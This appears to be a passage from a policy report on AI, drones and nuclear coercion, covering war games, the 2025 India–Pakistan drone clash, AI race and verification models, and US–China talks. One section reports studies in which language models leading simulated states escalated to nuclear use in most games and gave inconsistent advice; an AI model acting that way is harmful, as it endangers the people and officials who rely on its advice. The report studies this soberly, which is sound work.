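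Other games suggest that players would readily attack such networks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover Institution's war-gaming programme, and two colleagues gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a secret way to hack the other side's nuclear command system, and many of the groups used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Automating more of a nuclear command system could give an attacker more to hack and leave fewer people to notice the intrusion.

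A person can also stop a machine's mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on. Officers with a better system might trust it more and be less likely to question its warnings.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed states to attack each other with large numbers of drones. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

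| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| 7 May | India fires missiles and other precision weapons at nine sites, which it calls terrorist camps. Pakistan shoots down several Indian aircraft. |
| 8–9 May | Both sides send drones. India attacks air defences, including a radar at Lahore, and says Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones toward 36 places. |
| 10 May | India strikes Pakistani air bases with missiles. Pakistan fires missiles at Indian bases. A ceasefire begins that afternoon. |

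India used the Harop, an Israeli drone that can home in on a radar and crash into it, and said Pakistan had sent Turkish-made Songar drones. India later admitted losing aircraft, without saying how many, and said all its pilots had returned. Both air forces reportedly kept their crewed aircraft on their own side of the border. Neither army invaded, and the fighting lasted four days.

Lin-Greenberg's theory could explain part of this restraint. Drones let both governments hit back without risking pilots, and neither treated the loss of its own drones as a reason for a much larger attack. But within two days of the first drone attacks, India was hitting air bases with missiles. The drones may even have made those strikes easier by exposing or destroying air defences.

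Nuclear danger is another explanation. One of the bases India hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials let it be known that the body in charge of those weapons would meet, but the defence minister then denied it. This looks like brinkmanship, whether or not anyone planned it. President Trump says American pressure ended the fighting, whereas India says the two countries' military commanders settled it directly after Pakistan asked to stop. By then, both governments could also claim success, India for striking deep inside Pakistan and Pakistan for shooting down Indian jets.

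These explanations are compatible, and four days of fighting is too little evidence to separate them. The case partly supports the claim that losing a drone provokes little retaliation, but it counts against the stronger claim that drones keep a crisis limited, because the violence grew after they arrived. It provides little evidence about autonomy, since people chose most of the targets in advance or flew the drones themselves.

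### When language models play the leaders

Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play out simulated nuclear crises, which cost little to repeat and put nobody in danger. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed state. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced.

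At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. No model ever made a concession, though the options ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

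GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against the other models, but it won six of the eight games with deadlines, often by escalating sharply just before time ran out. Alexander George thought a demand needs a time limit to work, but these games suggest that a deadline can also lead the losing side to gamble. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

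Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country in a board game. The country could win by launching a nuclear weapon at an opponent that could not retaliate.

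| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Task | Lead a state through a whole crisis | Choose one response to a scenario | Choose the final move of a game |
| Size | 21 games | About 380,000 answers | 30 runs per model, situation and language |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | Under 2% of answers on escalation, for every model | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and situation |

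Differences in design explain much of this gap. A model in Payne's games had many turns to cross the nuclear threshold, and every game ended with a winner, so giving way meant losing. In Touchent's game, launching was always the winning move. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no score at stake. Even so, the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers about escalation.

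Small changes also altered the models' answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of escalation questions. On average, the models they tested chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

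Such games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Unlike a government, a model doesn't risk losing cities or votes, and it learned about nuclear strategy from texts in which Cold War theorists discussed using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts'.

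The games are better evidence about software that governments might use for advice. An official who asked a model only once would not know that it might recommend something else if asked again. Jensen and colleagues warn that if such tools often list a nuclear threat among the sensible options, officials may come to see such threats as normal.

### Who can build the drones?

A state can use drones to keep a conflict limited only if it has enough of them to absorb losses. Ukraine said it made more than two million drones in 2024. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year in late 2025, when its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said it aimed to buy at least a million over the next two or three years. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, 50,000 drones would last five months.

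China has a large advantage in production. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's commercial drones, and Chinese factories dominate the supply of small motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers. The motors also need rare-earth magnets, which China's mineral controls cover.

Beijing has already used this chokepoint. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio depended on a Chinese battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone while it looked for other suppliers. The sanctions hurt the company without stopping American support for Taiwan. Since September 2023, China has also required export licences for certain drones and parts with military uses.

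The United States, for its part, has restricted purchases of foreign drones. A 2019 law barred its armed forces from buying Chinese drones or drones with certain Chinese parts. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and critical parts, with some later exemptions. These measures protect the United States against sabotage and a sudden Chinese embargo, but they make drones more expensive while new factories get started.

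Other countries can make batteries and motors more easily than advanced chips, so this Chinese leverage should fade faster than American leverage over chipmaking. China's leverage is greatest at the start of a war, before new factories can replace losses. An embargo could also make a crisis more dangerous by leaving a state short of drones. Lin-Greenberg expects states with small drone fleets to lose patience sooner when a rival shoots drones down, and a state that ran out of drones would have to send crews instead.

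### What the two governments have put in writing

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. American and Chinese statements about other weapons allow machines a much larger role.

| Statement | Who made it | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
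| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Published policy | A person takes part in all steps critical to a president's nuclear decision |
| Paper for UN weapons talks, 2022 | China | Written proposal | A ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 | United States | Published policy | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States and dozens of others, but not China | Written but not binding | Responsible use of military AI |
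| Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, November 2024 | Both | Each government's written summary, with no signed agreement | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. China's proposal would ban a weapon only if, among other conditions, nobody could stop it once it had started. A weapon with an off switch would therefore not be banned, even if it chose its own targets. In September 2026, Xi called for human control of AI as a general principle but set no rule for weapons.

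The Lima statement is therefore the most specific commitment both governments have written down, and it covers only nuclear weapons. It leaves open whether a president who approves a computer's recommendation within two minutes is in control. Lonergan notes that the two countries have struggled to agree on what human control means for AI-enabled weapons. Neither could easily check the other's compliance, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered its launch.

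A government would have to tell its rival about an automated nuclear threat to gain bargaining power from it, and doing so would openly break the Lima commitment. It could keep the automation secret if its only aim were to ensure retaliation.

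## What would make a coercive settlement last?

A lasting settlement needs assurance as well as threats, because the rival must believe that complying will keep it safe. Putting a machine in charge of a threat can make the threat more believable, but it doesn't provide that assurance. Strong coercers find this assurance hardest to give, and a country that pulled far ahead in AI might become very strong within a few years.

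### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a coercer's threats more credible but can make its assurances less credible. A strong state can punish a target that refuses, but it can also accept a concession and then demand another, because the target has little ability to punish it for breaking its word.

Suppose a country leading in AI tells a rival to give up a project worth 4 to the rival. The table applies the compliance condition from the start of this report.

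| | Modest lead | Overwhelming lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the leader could do | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of harm if the rival refuses | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of harm if it complies | 10% | 80% |
| Harm avoided by complying | 5 | 3 |
| Rival's decision | Complies | Refuses |

The overwhelming leader can do three times as much harm and is more likely to do it, yet the rival refuses because it expects harm either way. A small improvement in assurance would change its mind. The rival would comply if it thought complying would bring harm 76% of the time instead of 80%.

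### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A rival in this position might not only refuse but also attack before the lead became overwhelming. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls trampling. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make it possible to trample a nuclear power, but a rival might attack merely because it feared that AI would.

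The rival has to judge whether AI can give a country enough of an advantage to trample others, whether the United States will get that advantage, and whether it would then use it that way. Suppose that being trampled would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 40, so that it attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 40%. If it puts the three chances at 50%, 60% and 80%, the combined chance is 24% and it waits. If technical progress raises the first two to 90% each, the combined chance is 65%. To prevent an attack, Washington would then have to persuade the rival that the third chance was below 49%. Assurances that are good enough today may therefore fail as the technology improves, even if American intentions stay the same.

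Patell and Guest describe two further obstacles. A state's conduct while others can still resist it is weak evidence of what it would do once they can't. And a penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Governments also change. A rival might trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear that the prospect of dominance would change the current one.

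States usually make promises credible by accepting some cost, but most such costs work badly here.

| Type of cost | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The state pays only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Dominating a rival may be worth far more |
| The state pays now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| The state pays later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
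| The state pays now and recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit might have to be enormous |

Suppose that dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If a preventive war would mean a loss of 40 for either of them, the restrained government would pay up to 40 to avoid it, while the aggressive one would pay up to 140, the avoided loss plus the gain from domination. Spending money to look peaceful therefore doesn't show whether a government is restrained. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, here 100.

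Some proposals for making a settlement last need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and its AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But developers can't yet train models to follow such documents reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply undo that training.

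Congress could also insist on a say before any first strike. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved troops and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over in an hour. The Pentagon could also stop using its strictest level of secrecy for weapons derived from AI, although announcing the change might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

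Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would make it materially harder for the United States to break its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or systems that automatically disable American data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly provided that UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

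All of these ideas have serious weaknesses. The United States might recapture its chips by force, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that a third country could attack them too. Either side might fool the sensors used to determine who struck first. A false alarm could disable the data centres of a country that had kept its word. Patell and Guest concede that such measures probably wouldn't fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would be dominant and hostile. They expect the measures to work better with a rival that is less sure, especially one that thinks it will catch up and needs protection only until then.

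### Would both countries rather not race?

Promises about how to use a decisive lead matter less if neither country races for one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* from dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. A country whose rival is being careful gains by accelerating if

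(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the average benefit of a better chance of being first. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 25%, it equals 20, so the outcome depends on whether the loss from the shared danger is more or less than 20.

| | Shared danger costs 10 | Shared danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
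| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the danger lowers payoffs by 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. If it lowers them by 30, each country does best to do what its rival does, so mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence belongs to the second case, which it calls a trust dilemma. It argues that if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, then racing is extremely dangerous. An advance fast enough to defeat every other military would provoke attacks and leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system were controlled, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

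They don't recommend that one country stop alone. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, so a government that cares only about national survival would go ahead.

The payoffs determine how much a state must trust its rival before it should hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. With the payoffs in the right-hand column of the previous table, that chance has to be more than 67%. Their conclusion that far-from-perfect verification would be enough therefore depends on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint.

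A lasting settlement also depends on both governments seeing the danger. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma than a trust dilemma. If Chinese leaders saw a trust dilemma but thought Trump did not, they would expect him to race and would have reason to race too.

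### How a breakthrough shortens the future

Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma may still hold back if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each threatens to race in every later round if the other races once. Let *T* be what a country gets in a round when only it races, *R* what each gets when both hold back, and *P* what each gets when both race. The discount factor *δ* is again the value today of a benefit worth 1 next round.

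Holding back forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is therefore stable if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, holding back is worth at least as much as cheating only if *δ* is at least 0.5. If *δ* is 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

AGI could end this game, because a country that has it may no longer fear punishment. Suppose that each round has a 40% chance of a breakthrough, after which neither side gets anything more. The next round then happens only 60% of the time, which reduces the effective *δ* from 0.8 to 0.48. Holding back is then worth 5.8 and cheating 5.9, so restraint fails. At these payoffs, restraint can last only if the chance of a breakthrough is at most 37.5% per round.

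But restraint might delay the breakthrough. If the chance of a breakthrough were only 10% per round while both countries held back and 40% once either raced, holding back would be worth 10.7 and cheating would still be worth 5.9. An agreement to go slowly could therefore help sustain itself. It would be in danger if either government came to believe a breakthrough was close whatever the two of them did, perhaps because a third country was working on one.

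In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues include both the prize for reaching AGI first and the benefits of ordinary AI progress along the way. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by 10 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development is stable when its ordinary benefits exceed those of accelerating alone by more than about 1.1 per round. If the chance is 40%, the difference must exceed about 6.7. Careful development might bring such an advantage by producing systems that customers and armies trust, but a faster programme could just as easily bring in more money.

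These results assume that a country finds out immediately when its rival cheats. If cheating stayed hidden for two rounds, the cheater would collect *T* twice, and restraint would require *δ* to be at least 0.71. The highest chance of a breakthrough that restraint could survive would fall from 37.5% to about 12%.

### Inspections that reveal too much

To catch cheating quickly, each country would have to let its rival look closely at its AI projects. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare mainly because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its enemies. Saddam Hussein, for example, feared that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran.

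Sometimes no level of inspection is both intrusive enough to satisfy a country's rival and limited enough for the country itself to accept. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 units more to a country than racing, and that its rival wants at least a 50% chance of catching it if it cheats. Satellites would expose no secrets but would catch cheating only 20% of the time. Letting inspectors count the country's chips would raise the chance to 60% and expose secrets worth 1 unit. Letting them read its code would raise the chance to 90% but expose secrets worth 5. Only counting chips is acceptable to both sides. If better algorithms let a secret project run on so few chips that counting them caught cheating only 40% of the time, no option would be acceptable to both.

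Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. The difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| Uses are easy to tell apart | Missile silos: satellites can count them | Aircraft: a bomber doesn't look like an airliner |
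| Uses are hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment: inspectors must go inside, but only at a few plants | General-purpose AI: inspectors would need access almost everywhere |

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call the last position a "dead zone" for arms control. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. A government could protect its military secrets by keeping superintelligence training away from the computers that run its military AI.

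Better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make monitoring harder. A data centre's size also does not show whether it is serving customers or running AI systems that do research.

As Patell and Guest explain, verification has to make a rival confident both that the AI systems it knows about meet the agreed limits and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Random checks could help with the known data centres. If a forbidden project used 5% of a country's declared chips, inspectors who examined the recent work of 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one the project had used. They would learn nothing about the work on the chips they didn't check. These checks would require chips that keep trustworthy records, and related hardware for enforcing limits on AI may take several years to develop.

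Random checks can't find chips that a country never declared. To find those, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, which is easier while so few factories make the most advanced ones. American export controls may be making this harder in the long run by encouraging China to build its own factories, whose output foreigners can't easily count.

Vaynman and Volpe propose moving AI out of the dead zone through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. A government planning to cheat, however, gains most by keeping its military systems indistinguishable from civilian ones. The cartel could punish a company that ignored the standard, but it would have more trouble detecting a secret copy of a civilian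 model on a military computer.

### Making an attack less attractive

If inspections prove impossible, governments can still try to discourage attacks without limiting AI. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to do this: protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success times the value of success exceeds the attacker's expected losses. Protection lowers the chance of success, and the threat of retaliation raises the expected losses. Reassurance lowers the value of success, which is large when the attacker is very afraid of the project.

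| Defender's policy | Chance of success | Value of success | Cost to the attacker | Net value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Protection | 20% | 50 | 20 | −10 |
| Punishment | 60% | 50 | 35 | −5 |
| Reassurance | 60% | 30 | 20 | −2 |
| A little of each | 50% | 40 | 25 | −5 |
| Protection that frightens the rival | 20% | 120 | 20 | 4 |

Modest steps of all three kinds can together be enough. But protection can backfire if it looks like a bid for dominance, as in the last row. Concealment is especially risky because it also makes verification harder. Mueller stresses that punishment works poorly against sabotage or assassination when the attacker is unknown.

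Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy relies mainly on protection, not on winning the AI race or slowing it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry able to ride out an attack, as second-strike nuclear forces can, and to develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The United States could begin without an agreement with China, which is a large advantage while the two governments trust each other so little.

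Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines protection with more reassurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the reverse of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each would keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and prepare American society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". He accepts that promises alone would achieve little and wants both countries to be able to retaliate in many ways if attacked.

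Both strategies work best if AI improves gradually. A country that has protected its power grid and dispersed its data centres can survive a rival's moderate lead, but these measures might not help against a sudden advance that made its whole military obsolete. If progress is more sudden than Mazarr expects, the most dangerous period would begin before either country had inspections good enough to replace resilience.

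Some of Mazarr's proposals also conflict. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each would know less about the other, and there would be more false alarms that could lead either to break a promise not to attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have begun

Official talks on AI have so far concentrated on communication. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had held talks. The announcement of the dialogue and incident channel came days later, at the Washington summit.

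The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* are only a few sentences long and set the next exchange for November. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. The channel would let each side warn the other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The announced terms provide for no inspections or penalty for cheating, so the dialogue does little to change the payoffs in a race.

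A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But by early December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised exchange between officials had taken place or that the channel was working.

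Even a simple communication channel can prevent a misunderstanding if both sides use it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty* during their war with Egypt, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the ship only to investigate. By contrast, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

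Regular talks could also help with assurance. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic promises as weak evidence because they are so easy to make, but repeated meetings give a rival some warning if a government's aims start to change.

A warning about an AI incident would be harder to send than Johnson's message about aircraft. A government that reported losing control of a powerful model would also be telling its rival that it had built one. It might wait until the damage was visible, and by then the rival could already have mistaken the incident for an attack.
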